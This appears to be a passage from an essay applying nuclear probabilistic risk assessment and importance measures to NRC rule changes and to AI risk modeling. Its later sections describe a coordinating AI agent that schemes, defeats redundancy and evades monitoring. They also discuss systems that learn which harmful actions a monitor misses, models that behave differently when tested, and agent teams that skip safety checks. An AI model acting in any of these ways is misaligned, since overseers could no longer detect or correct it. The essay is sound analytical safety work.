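At a July 2025 meeting with the NRC, industry representatives questioned the index's relevance, citing past performance and the effort needed to maintain the index. The Nuclear Energy Institute formally recommended eliminating it in April 2026, according to *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting* (Benney, 2026). The NRC's *ROP Task Force FAQ/Whitepaper Log* (2026) lists that request as under review, and the agenda for a July 23 meeting, the NRC's *ROP Bi-Monthly* (2026), still included the status of the industry's papers. The revised inspection procedures were due to start on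 July 1, while the request was unresolved.

Some evidence supports the industry's position. According to King, every performance indicator that left green between 2015 and 2024 involved a plant transient, a disturbance such as a sudden shutdown. That implies that the equipment index stayed green at every plant for ten years and so gave inspectors little help in deciding where to go next.

But ten years of green ratings could mean that the equipment was reliable or that the index is slow to detect problems, and the four-pump example shows how the index could miss them for a time. The case for removing the index would be stronger if the NRC compared its ratings with the equipment problems inspectors found over the same decade. With fewer inspection hours, the agency also has more use for a measure based on data plants already collect.

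### Changing a plant without asking first

The July 2026 proposals would give owners a new use for CDF and LERF. Under 10 CFR 50.59, an owner can already change a plant without prior NRC approval if the change meets certain criteria. One criterion is that the change must not cause a "more than minimal increase" in the likelihood or consequences of an accident. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* explains that owners could choose to use PRA results to judge this, provided they also consider defense in depth and safety margins. The older analysis of specified accidents would still apply.

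This use requires recalculating the whole change, and importance measures only support that calculation. Suppose the two-pump plant needs cooling once in ten years and every cooling failure damages the core. The Birnbaum importance is then 0.002 per year for pump A and 0.001 per year for pump B. If testing pump A less often raised its failure probability from 0.01 to 0.0104, the CDF would rise by 0.0000008 per year. Raising pump B's failure probability from 0.02 to 0.0208 would add the same amount.

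For license changes, the NRC treats an increase below 0.000001 per year as very small. If it used that figure here too, each change would pass alone, but together they would add 0.0000016 and fail. An owner could therefore make both changes without approval by testing each one separately. A sound version of the rule would need a running total, or at least a fixed starting point for measuring each new change.

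According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026), a second change to 10 CFR 50.59 would let owners switch to new safety analysis methods that now require NRC review, provided they adopted an acceptable program for checking models and their uncertainty. The NRC would then review the checking process instead of each new model.

Both changes remained proposals after the comment period closed on August 31. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh told reporters in July that the commissioners would probably review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In October, the NRC completed a rule on government reactor demonstrations that does not include the new test for plant changes.

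### New kinds of reactor

The October rule amends both the older licensing regulations and Part 53, a separate framework the NRC published in March 2026. Power Magazine describes Part 53 as risk-informed and "technology-inclusive", meaning that, unlike most American reactor regulations, it is not written specifically for water-cooled reactors.

Fixed importance thresholds fit some new designs poorly. Suppose a new reactor has a CDF of 0.0000001 per year. If a component with a RAW of 2 were certain to fail, the CDF would rise by only 0.0000001 per year, a tenth of the increase that the NRC treats as very small at existing plants. For a reactor whose fuel is already liquid, "core damage" needs a new definition before anyone can calculate a RAW. New designs also have few failure records, which makes FV especially uncertain.

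For reactors licensed under the older regulations, the July package starts from accidents instead of importance rankings. The NRC proposes to define which events a design must withstand, focusing on "credible, realistic risks", because those events determine which equipment needs stricter treatment. This approach can be used before a detailed PRA exists, but it brings back the weakness that led to 10 CFR 50.69, since equipment can matter to overall risk even if it plays no part in the chosen accidents.

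In a September letter released by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray criticized the number of simultaneous changes. They counted 27 rulemakings and questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated their cumulative effect on safety. Their most detailed concerns were about radiation limits, but they also asked what performance thresholds would lead the agency to restore a requirement it had removed. The performance index could provide such a threshold for the reliability of safety equipment if the NRC keeps the index and continues to count failures separately.

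## Building a risk model of an AI system

Analysts of AI systems have the same problems as analysts of new reactor designs, but more severely. They have no agreed top event, no list of parts with known failure rates and few recorded accidents. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's code of practice asks developers to model serious risks with "state of the art" methods but does not define them. The report draws on a workshop with 22 experts. People behind the three main current methods helped write it, so it is well informed but not an outside review.

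### What the analyst has to settle first

The top event must be defined precisely enough that its occurrences can be counted. Some AI safety policies refer to "meaningful uplift" in making a biological weapon, which the workshop report describes as too vague to enforce consistently. California's Senate Bill 53 is more specific, covering risks that could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. An analyst could turn this into a top event by adding a time period and a causal condition, such as an incident within the next year that does more than $1 billion in damage and would not have happened without the AI system.

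The analyst also has to draw a boundary around the system. Jackson and colleagues include the tools, interfaces and supporting software as well as the AI model. The boundary has to be wider still for deliberate misuse, because the probability of a theft depends on how many people attempt it and how well the victims defend themselves. A high score on a hacking test is therefore only one input to the risk estimate. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) criticizes published risk estimates that mostly stop at such scores.

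The next step is to list the failures and safeguards. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that this cannot be an ordinary parts list. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers and combine their failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a modern neural network into working parts in the same way. The basic events therefore have to be things people can observe from outside, such as the system writing working attack code, a filter missing a dangerous request or a reviewer approving a bad result.

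Finally, the analyst needs a probability with a range for each of these events, and the logic that connects them to the top event. Without the logic, the analyst can't recalculate the probability of the top event for the case where a safeguard fails, and so can't compute RAW or Birnbaum importance, however good the probabilities are.

### Hazard lists and risk bands

Wisakanto and colleagues focus mostly on listing the ways a system could cause harm. Assessors work through four groups of system "aspects": capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances (what the system's tools and access allow it to do) and the areas of society it could affect. For each aspect, they consider the harm the system could do by being good or bad at something. They then trace pathways forward from the system to possible harms, as in an event tree, and backward from harms to the system, as in a fault tree.

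The assessors place the likelihood and severity of each risk in broad bands, which may span an order of magnitude, because there is too little data for precise figures. A workbook combines the results into a report card. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, quote the formula that the framework suggests for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

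An analyst can roughly estimate FV from probability bands. Suppose two pathways lead to the same harm and both have a probability between 0.001 and 0.01. The first pathway's share of the risk could be anywhere from 9 to 91 percent, so the analyst cannot rank the two. But if one pathway is four tenfold bands below the other, its share is at most 0.1 percent, and the analyst can set it aside even with an FV threshold as low as 0.005 (0.5 percent). If it is only three bands below, its share could be as high as 1 percent, which is above that threshold.

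RAW and Birnbaum importance are harder to obtain. The assessors would have to re-estimate every affected pathway with one safeguard assumed to have failed, and a doubling of risk could fall within a single band and go undetected. The method is therefore most useful for finding what belongs in the model and for discarding minor pathways.

### From an AI capability to a financial loss

Scenario-based models cover fewer risks but give numbers for each step. The analyst chooses a scenario and estimates how often someone attempts it, how likely each attempt is to succeed and how much harm a successful attempt causes. They first make these estimates for a world without useful AI, then repeat them for AI systems of increasing ability.

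Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Their worked example concerns criminal groups of about ten people who attack medium-sized companies. The groups get in through flaws in internet-facing software, copy the company's data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom. Without AI, the estimated loss is:

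Annual loss = groups × attempts per group × probability of success × loss per success

= 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million

| Input | 5th percentile | Best estimate | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |

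These estimates combine records with a lot of judgment. Murray and colleagues arrived at 10 groups by starting with about 700 criminal affiliates and assuming that 200 of them were ten-person groups. They then assumed that 40 percent of these groups attack companies of the right size, that 40 percent of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 percent of those get in through software flaws. They estimated the number of attempts at 150 a year from staff time, 350 from records of past successes and 400 from the income a group would need, and settled on 200.

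Changing only the number of groups to 1 or 40 makes the annual loss $10 million or $410 million, respectively. This uncertainty affects a ranking less, because the number of groups multiplies the whole result and so cancels out of RAW and FV within the scenario. It does not cancel when an analyst combines several scenarios, because it affects how much each one contributes to the total.

The 6.4 percent probability of success is the product of the probabilities of a series of steps, all of which the attackers must complete. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of hackers' tactics, and form a single minimal cut set in which each basic event is the failure of the victim's defenses at one step. The table uses the published estimates for four of the steps. The importance values are not in the original paper and were calculated with the formulas for the two-pump system.

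| Step | Probability that attackers succeed | FV | RAW | Birnbaum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread through the network | 0.65 | 1 | 1.54 | 0.098 |
| Encrypt files and disrupt work | 0.80 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.080 |
| Collect sensitive data | 0.90 | 1 | 1.11 | 0.071 |
| Keep control of the malicious software | 0.90 | 1 | 1.11 | 0.071 |

FV cannot rank the steps because they are all in the only cut set, so each has an FV of 1. According to the model, blocking any one step would prevent the whole loss. The RAW of each step is 1 divided by the attackers' probability of success at that step. These values are low because the attackers usually succeed already, so losing the defense would add little risk.

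Murray and colleagues did not ask their experts how AI would change steps with a baseline probability of at least 85 percent. This saves effort and changes the risk estimate little, since even certain success at such a step would raise the risk by less than a fifth. But defenders should still consider those steps, because halving the attackers' chance of success at any step halves the risk, and defenses that currently stop few attackers may be the cheapest to improve.

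A realistic ranking must also account for the attackers' alternatives. The methodology paper by Murray and colleagues provides an OR gate for routes that attackers can try together and a CHOICE gate for routes they must choose between. Suppose phishing works half the time, exploiting a software flaw works a fifth of the time, and attackers choose phishing in four cases out of five. The probability of a break-in is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44. If the victim blocks phishing and attackers still choose it as often as before, the probability falls to 0.04, for an RRW of 11. If they all switch to software flaws, it falls only to 0.2, for an RRW of 2.2. Attackers, unlike pumps, respond to better defenses, so the ordinary calculation can exaggerate the benefit of blocking one route.

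### Adding AI to the scenario

To estimate the effect of AI on the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine agreed. The experts considered tasks of increasing difficulty from two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. For each task, they estimated the risk model's inputs, assuming that attackers had an AI able to solve that task and all easier ones. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, because there were ten inputs and five tasks for each input. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop and made a second round of estimates.

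The experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert's estimate was a third of the figure for a world without AI, which suggests that the expert had overlooked that figure. Another expert gave the same answer for every task, regardless of difficulty.

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues replaced the experts with an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five different specialists. In the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the two, the AI's probabilities were within 6 percent of the experts' on average. Its quantities were up to 70 percent lower than the experts', and its estimates of the increase in total loss were in some cases less than a tenth of theirs. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be much too low.

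With AI systems available in October 2025, the estimated loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Part of that fall was an artifact, because the AI estimator often produced narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

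They also ran two sensitivity analyses. The first divides the increase in loss among the inputs using Shapley values, the method described earlier for dividing responsibility for a system failure. Because the model multiplies its inputs, each input's share is proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which it grew. If AI doubled the number of attackers and raised their chance of success by half, the loss would triple, and the two inputs would account for 63 and 37 percent of the change. Across the nine scenarios, none of the four main inputs was consistently the largest contributor, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest. This analysis shows which inputs account for AI's effect on the risk, whereas RAW would show how much the risk would rise if a defense failed.

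The second analysis used Borgonovo's index, which measures how much the spread of possible losses would change if the analyst learned the true value of one input. All four main inputs contributed similarly to the uncertainty, so better data on any one of them would leave most of it.

The nine models have one large gap for anyone who wants to rank an AI developer's safeguards, which is that they contain none. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, since determined users could still get around the safeguards of leading models. They suggest adding the probability of access as another factor. If a is the share of attackers who get access, then

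Loss = loss without AI + a × (loss with unrestricted AI − loss without AI)

This is a straight line, like the one for a pump's failure probability, so the analyst can calculate the measures the same way. Suppose unrestricted AI would double the ransomware loss from $102 million to $204 million, and the safeguards keep half the attackers from using it. The loss is then $153 million, the RAW of the safeguards as a whole is 204 ÷ 153 = 1.33, and their RRW is 153 ÷ 102 = 1.5. To rank individual safeguards, the analyst would have to divide *a* into the separate failures that let an attacker through.

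### When steps depend on each other

Multiplying probabilities along a chain of steps can give the wrong importance measures even when the overall probability is right. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of two steps 80 percent of the time, while the rest succeed at each step 20 percent of the time. Half of all attackers pass the first step. Those who pass are mostly skilled, so 68 percent of them also pass the second, and the probability of a successful attack is 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34.

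If the defense at the first step fails completely, the unskilled attackers also reach the second step, where the average success rate is then only 50 percent. The risk is therefore 0.5 and the RAW is 1.47. Simply replacing the first step's 0.5 with 1 gives a risk of 0.68 and a RAW of 2, both too high.

A Bayesian network can avoid this mistake. It is a diagram in which arrows show which events influence which others, and each event has a probability for every combination of outcomes of the events that influence it. In the example, arrows would run from the attacker's skill to both steps. The cyber models are simple Bayesian networks in which each step depends only on the previous step and a test score. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that such a network cannot answer every question about how success at one step affects the chance of success at another.

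*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller use of these networks, with a case study on phishing. According to the workshop report, the aim is to estimate the probability that a threat crosses a limit that would trigger a response, such as a pause in deployment. The network can include defenses and other safeguards as separate events.

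That makes it the best fit for importance measures. Once the network has all its probabilities, an analyst can set a safeguard to failed or working, recalculate the top event, and obtain every measure except the cut-set version of FV. The analyst has to force the safeguard's state without changing the probabilities of its causes, as when a crew switches a pump off for maintenance.

The number of probabilities needed for an event doubles with each yes-or-no influence on it, so an event with three influences needs 8 and an event with ten needs 1,024. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, such as attackers adapting to a defense that then adapts to them. In the workshop report, Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume independence, although an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. There is no consensus on which type of diagram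 suits which risk, and many participants doubted that more detail was worthwhile when the data were so poor.

### What tests, incidents and experts can supply

Some of the probabilities in an AI risk model can be measured, but usually not the ones that link a capability to real-world harm.

| Probability or quantity | Best available source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The system can perform a given task | Benchmark | The system may behave differently when it detects a test |
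| AI helps people complete one step | Trial with and without AI | Expensive, and soon out of date |
| Users get past a safeguard | Attempts by hired testers | Real attackers may use other methods |
| Attacks occur without AI, and cost a given amount | Incident records | Failed and unreported attacks are missing |
| AI attracts new attackers | Expert judgment | Hardly any data to check it against |
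| A future system causes a disaster | Expert judgment | No past cases |

Rare failures are hard to measure even with direct tests. Valve V has a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 per use. To show with 95 percent confidence that a safeguard fails less often than that, testers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure, all under conditions that resemble real use. That may be feasible for an automatic filter, but not for a person who reviews the system's work.

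Incident records often show that an attack happened but not whether AI made it possible. As criminals come to use AI routinely, it will also become harder to find out how often they would have succeeded without it. The workshop participants expected that reliable estimates of AI's effect might then require trials with recruited volunteers.

Analysts fill the remaining gaps with expert judgment, as they do in parts of nuclear risk assessment. Murray and colleagues falsified three of twelve probabilities in a cyber model to check whether a reviewer was paying attention, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved one person and estimates of familiar attacks without AI. It provides little evidence of how well anyone can predict the effects of a system that does not exist yet.

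Workshop participants disagreed about using AI models as substitute experts. The models are cheap to run and can produce thousands of estimates, which few specialists have time to make. But a capable system might bias its estimates of the risk from systems like itself, and the bias would be hard to detect because there are few outcomes to compare the estimates with.

### Failures that nobody has listed

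The most serious objection to this approach is that PRA assumes analysts can list the important failures in advance. A pump can fail in a limited number of ways, but a general-purpose AI system can take on tasks its developers never considered, gain abilities with each new version and find ways around its safeguards that nobody has tried. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modeling such a system to modeling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

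Reactor models are incomplete too, which is why the expert panels under 10 CFR 50.69 look for accidents the analysts left out. But reactor analysts have had decades of operation to find the gaps, and plants change slowly.

One way to make a risk model less likely to miss hazards is to search for them more systematically, as Wisakanto and colleagues do with their list of aspects. This should uncover hazards that a brainstorming session would miss, though they accept that no current method can guarantee safety. Another way is to define the model's events more broadly. An expert who estimates the chance that a hostile state will get into a network can allow for unfamiliar methods, while a detailed model includes only the methods someone has written down. However, with broader events the analyst can no longer rank the defenses against each method.

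Analysts can also add an allowance for unlisted causes, called a leak term. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that it matters but set it to zero for simplicity. Setting it to zero affects importance measures as well as the total risk. Suppose the listed failures have a combined probability of 0.001, which would rise to 0.005 if a safeguard failed, so the safeguard's RAW is 5. If unlisted failures add another 0.001 whether or not the safeguard works, its RAW falls to 0.006 ÷ 0.002 = 3. But if the safeguard also helps prevent unlisted failures, and losing it would raise their probability from 0.001 to 0.01, its RAW is 0.015 ÷ 0.002 = 7.5. Leaving out unlisted failures therefore favors safeguards designed for known problems over more general ones, such as restricting what the system can access.

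Several workshop participants preferred to treat the results as lower bounds on the risk, which can show that a system is too dangerous but not that it is safe. The leak example shows that including the failures missing from the model could change how interventions rank. Such estimates may therefore be inadequate for comparing interventions, although the workshop report describes them as adequate for that purpose.

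Jackson and colleagues report more agreement on building several models with different assumptions. If all the models rank one safeguard above another, that ranking deserves more trust, even when their estimates of total risk differ widely. The models can still share a blind spot, especially if their authors consult the same experts and use the same tests.

Another reply is to stop relying on probabilities for the worst outcomes. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for events that society considers unacceptable. They recommend the same for advanced AI, but concede that developers can't yet give firm guarantees about systems whose inner workings they don't understand.

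Even with these replies, analysts cannot check a finished model against the disasters it describes, because those disasters have not happened. The workshop participants suggested testing parts of the model instead, for example by comparing its estimate for one step of an attack with the results of a trial in which novices attempt that step with and without AI. They also wanted analysts to record the assumptions behind every number and to revise the model when a more capable system or a new kind of attack appears, but they did not agree on how often to update it.

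## Directing safety spending on an AI system

An analyst can calculate importance measures for an AI system just as for a cooling system, once someone has written down the failures, their probabilities and the logic that connects them. The *Nuclear Safety* page of the Delegation Risk Framework, a website about the risks of handing tasks to employees, software or AI agents, applies reactor methods to a software company. The example is small enough to check by hand. Its top event is harmful code reaching production, the version of the software that customers use.

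Ozzie Gooen wrote the Delegation Risk Framework website in a few days with substantial help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. On its undated *About This Site* page, Gooen says the numbers are illustrative, not validated, and warns that some details may be hallucinated. The probabilities below are therefore invented, and only the method is worth testing.

### Three paths to production

| Path | Events that must all happen | Probability |
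|---|---|---|
| All checks fail | Code review fails (0.01), static analysis fails (0.01), tests pass bad code (0.01), a person approves it (0.1) | 0.0000001 |
| Faulty coordinator | The coordinating agent schemes (0.001), defeats redundancy (0.01), evades monitoring (0.01) | 0.0000001 |
| Human error | A person overrides the checks (0.01), with malicious intent (0.0001) | 0.000001 |

Static analysis inspects code automatically without running it, and the coordinating agent is an AI that assigns work to other agents. Each path is a minimal cut set. Gooen gives their combined baseline risk as 0.0000012 per year, which slightly misses the example's target of less than 0.000001. Even perfect code review would leave the risk at 0.0000011, so no single improvement outside the human-error path could meet the target.

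The tree also lacks an initiating event, so it doesn't include how many times a year a person or an AI agent writes harmful code. If that happened 100 times a year and the four checks failed at the stated rates each time, the first path would contribute 0.00001 per year, ten times as much as human error. A company whose agents write code all day would need to estimate this frequency first.

The tree also leaves out damage and covers only probability. Quantified Uncertainty's *Delegation Risk*, the project's repository page, defines the risk of delegating a task as the sum of each possible harm's probability multiplied by its damage. If a scheming coordinator did ten times as much damage as a malicious employee, their two paths would matter equally. The calculations below keep Gooen's figures and treat all harms as equally damaging.

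| Event | FV | RAW | Risk removed by halving its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious intent | 0.83 | 8,333 | 0.0000005 |
| Human override | 0.83 | 83.5 | 0.0000005 |
| Coordinator schemes | 0.083 | 84.3 | 0.00000005 |
| Coordinator defeats redundancy, or evades monitoring | 0.083 each | 9.3 each | 0.00000005 each |
| Code review, static analysis or testing fails | 0.083 each | 9.3 each | 0.00000005 each |
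| Human approves bad code | 0.083 | 1.75 | 0.00000005 |

### Testing the advice to follow RAW

Gooen advises giving components with a high RAW more redundancy, testing and maintenance, and repeats this as a main lesson: "Focus resources on high-RAW components". On the same page, Gooen also recommends investing in the human-error path because it contributes most to the total, which is a reason based on FV.

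The two recommendations agree on malicious intent, which ranks first by RAW and joint first by FV, but they conflict over the coordinating agent. Its RAW is slightly higher than that of human override, so a manager following RAW would treat the two alike. But halving the probability of an override removes ten times as much risk as halving the coordinating agent's. By the earlier rule of risk removed per dollar, halving the coordinating agent's probability is the better purchase only if it costs less than a tenth as much.

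RAW is still useful for deciding what to protect. A value of 8,333 for malicious intent means that the company depends heavily on its staff being honest. If a malicious person were certain to be present, the risk would be about 1 in 100. The company should be slow to weaken whatever makes it reasonable to assume honesty, such as background screening or limits on who can override the checks. It cannot add a spare or a maintenance schedule to malicious intent, so it has to translate the advice into safeguards before it can spend money on them.

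Human approval has the lowest RAW, 1.75, but cutting it to save staff time would be a mistake if the automatic checks share a weakness.

### Why nuclear thresholds flag everything

Under NEI's screening method, a RAW above 2 only makes a component a candidate for the safety-significant class, and the plant's owner, not the NRC, classifies the components. Gooen's claim in the Delegation Risk Framework's *Nuclear & Aerospace PRA* that "RAW > 2 triggers NRC action" is therefore wrong.

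The thresholds would not help a software company anyway. The lowest FV in the tree is 0.083, nearly 17 times the nuclear threshold of 0.005, so every event would be a candidate. All except human approval also have a RAW above 2.

This follows from the size of the tree, since with only three cut sets the average one contributes a third of the risk. An event that belongs to one of 200 equally likely cut sets has an FV of 0.005, so the threshold starts to separate events only in a much larger model. For a tree with nine events, comparing them directly is easier than choosing a cutoff.

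### When the checks share a weakness

The first path is so unlikely because Gooen multiplies four probabilities as if the checks failed independently. Suppose instead that a harmful change subtle enough to get past code review also gets past static analysis half the time and past testing half the time. The path then has a probability of

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.00025

The total rises about 209-fold, from 0.0000012 to 0.000251. The human-error path still contributes 0.000001, but its FV falls from 0.83 to 0.004, below even the nuclear threshold.

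| Event | FV if independent | FV if shared | RAW if independent | RAW if shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approves bad code | 0.083 | 0.996 | 1.75 | 10 |
| Malicious intent | 0.83 | 0.004 | 8,333 | 41 |
| Human override | 0.83 | 0.004 | 83.5 | 1.4 |
| Coordinator schemes | 0.083 | 0.0004 | 84.3 | 1.4 |

Human approval moves from the bottom of the RAW ranking to second place if the person's mistakes remain independent of the software's. Halving the failure probability of human approval now reduces risk by 0.000125, which is 2,500 times as much as before.

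A code review that catches 99 percent of harmful changes can add almost nothing if the other checks catch the same changes. Suppose that static analysis and testing each miss one harmful change in 100 overall, and that they fail independently of each other once the result of the review is known. Together they miss about 0.25 percent of harmful changes, and code review misses 99 percent of those. Switching the review off would therefore raise the total risk by only about 1 percent. If the checks were independent, switching it off would multiply the risk by nine.

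As with pump A, the risk after an unexplained failure is much higher, here about 100 times the baseline. But the 1 percent figure is the right one for deciding whether to keep paying for the review.

The failure probability of one half is an assumption, and it is more plausible for tests written by the same AI as the code than for an ordinary static analysis tool. If static analysis stayed independent and only testing failed half the time, the path would have a probability of 0.000005, still five times that of human error.

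Gooen's nuclear and aerospace page lists independence among the assumptions that do not carry over to AI, because components may share failures from training. The page also gives ranges for the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. These are 0.1 to 5 percent for well-engineered equipment and 5 to 25 percent for typical backups.

If 0.1 percent of code review failures also disabled the other two automatic checks, that would add 0.000001 to the risk, as much as the whole human-error path. At 25 percent, the shared failures would add 0.00025, the same as in the example above. Gooen's conclusion that human error dominates therefore does not hold across almost the entire range given on his website.

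The human-error path also has a hidden dependence, because a malicious employee would presumably try to override the checks far more often than a typical one. If such a person always succeeded, the path's probability would be 0.0001 instead of 0.000001.

### How much AI models' mistakes overlap

Researchers have measured shared mistakes among AI models in several ways, but none directly gives the tree's missing probabilities. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Errors were more correlated between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

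The overlap weakens voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the correct answer 98.4 percent of the time, but the vote did not always select it. The problem also affects questions without fixed options. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three leading companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

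Evidence from programming matches the fault tree more closely. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which people independently wrote versions of the same missile-defense program. AI coding agents wrote 48 versions that passed an initial screening, and each version ran on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake, made by many agents, was drawing a circle through three points when the task needed the smallest circle containing them.

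The agents came from different companies and wrote in three programming languages, yet of the 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same cases. The assumed figure of one half therefore seems reasonable when both checks are flawed. However, 27 of the 48 programs had no failures, so a second program chosen at random would often have had none.

Redundancy still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues combined the programs in every possible group of three and took a majority vote. The average fell from 387 failures per million cases to 131, but it would have been below one if the programs had failed independently. The vote eliminated rare mistakes but not those that several programs shared.

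In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied programs written by twelve models for 224 problems. Voting among three or five versions delivered only 43 or 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the versions came from one model, the figure was below 30 percent. Changing the prompt made little difference. Failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a program must handle, where a backup would be most valuable.

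The two research groups differ on whether better models will help. Kim and colleagues found more overlap among accurate models, while Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger programmers failed in more distinctive ways. The first group looked at whether models chose the same wrong option, and the second at whether they failed the same test. Neither result supports assuming that the overlap will disappear as models improve.

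Choosing models that differ in a relevant way helps somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how much more a compression program could shrink two models' answers together than separately, after correcting for the mix of characters used. On ten unrelated tests, pairs with little shared structure had about half as much excess overlap in their errors as pairs with the most. Similarity of meaning showed no such pattern. The method could help a company choose a second reviewer, but it would not eliminate the excess overlap.

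Direct tests of AI reviewers show a similar benefit. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the model that produced the work found 42.7 percent of planted errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7 percent. A weak outside reviewer offered no advantage. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) suggests that reviews can give poor results because a reviewer without a written specification can only compare the code with itself. Giving the reviewer the customer's requirements may therefore make the review more independent than adding another reviewer would.

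Some of the tree's individual figures also look optimistic. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 pieces of their own code with proven security flaws and missed 19 (21.3 percent). Using that figure for code review instead of 1 percent raises the first path to 0.0000021, twice the human-error path, even if every check is independent. The sample is small and covers only flaws that a mathematical checker could prove, but it is better evidence than the 1 percent figure, which was invented.

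These results affect which safeguards to fund. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail at once one time in 10 billion if their failures are independent, and one time in ten if they always fail together. They argue that research should often favor safeguards whose failures are least correlated with those of the others, even over more reliable ones.

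The coding tree supports this. With the shared weakness, adding an independent check that misses 30 percent of harmful changes would cut the first path from 0.00025 to 0.000075. Adding a check that misses only 1 percent overall, but fails half the time when the others have failed, would cut it to 0.000125, so the independent check helps more even though it is far less reliable overall.

### Teams that leave checking to others

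AI agents can also fail together without sharing a blind spot. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the one the agents wrote showed which goal they had favored.

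A team of one manager and eight programmers using Anthropic's Mythos Preview had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the last two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict a team's behavior from tests of one agent or from the team's results on another task.

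Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap. They explained the gap less well on the news task, where the link was consistent for only one model.

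Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasized safety. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and letting it change anyone's work was more effective. Combining this with a written safety specification worked best. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on tasks designed to set safety against business goals, so other teams may behave differently.

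In a fault tree, a check's failure probability can depend on how many other checks exist. Suppose one reviewer alone misses 1 percent of harmful changes. A company adds a second, and each now misses 10 percent because it relies on the other. If their misses are independent, 1 percent of harmful changes still get past both, so the second reviewer adds cost but no protection. An analyst who kept the original 1 percent for each reviewer would expect a hundredfold improvement.

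### Failures that adapt to safeguards

Attackers change their methods in response to defenses, as in the ransomware scenario, and developers can accidentally produce a similar effect in an AI system. If they retrain it until a monitor stops raising alarms, they may remove the harmful behavior or only the part the monitor can detect, and the monitor's record looks equally good either way.

An average failure rate is a poor guide to the risk from a system that can choose when to act. A monitor that misses 1 percent of randomly chosen harmful actions might miss nearly all the harmful actions of a system that has learned which ones it misses. In Gooen's tree, a scheming coordinator defeats the redundancy and evades monitoring 1 percent of the time each. If it could choose its moments well enough to succeed half the time at each, the probability of its path would rise from 0.0000001 to 0.00025,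 and the coordinator would account for almost all the risk.

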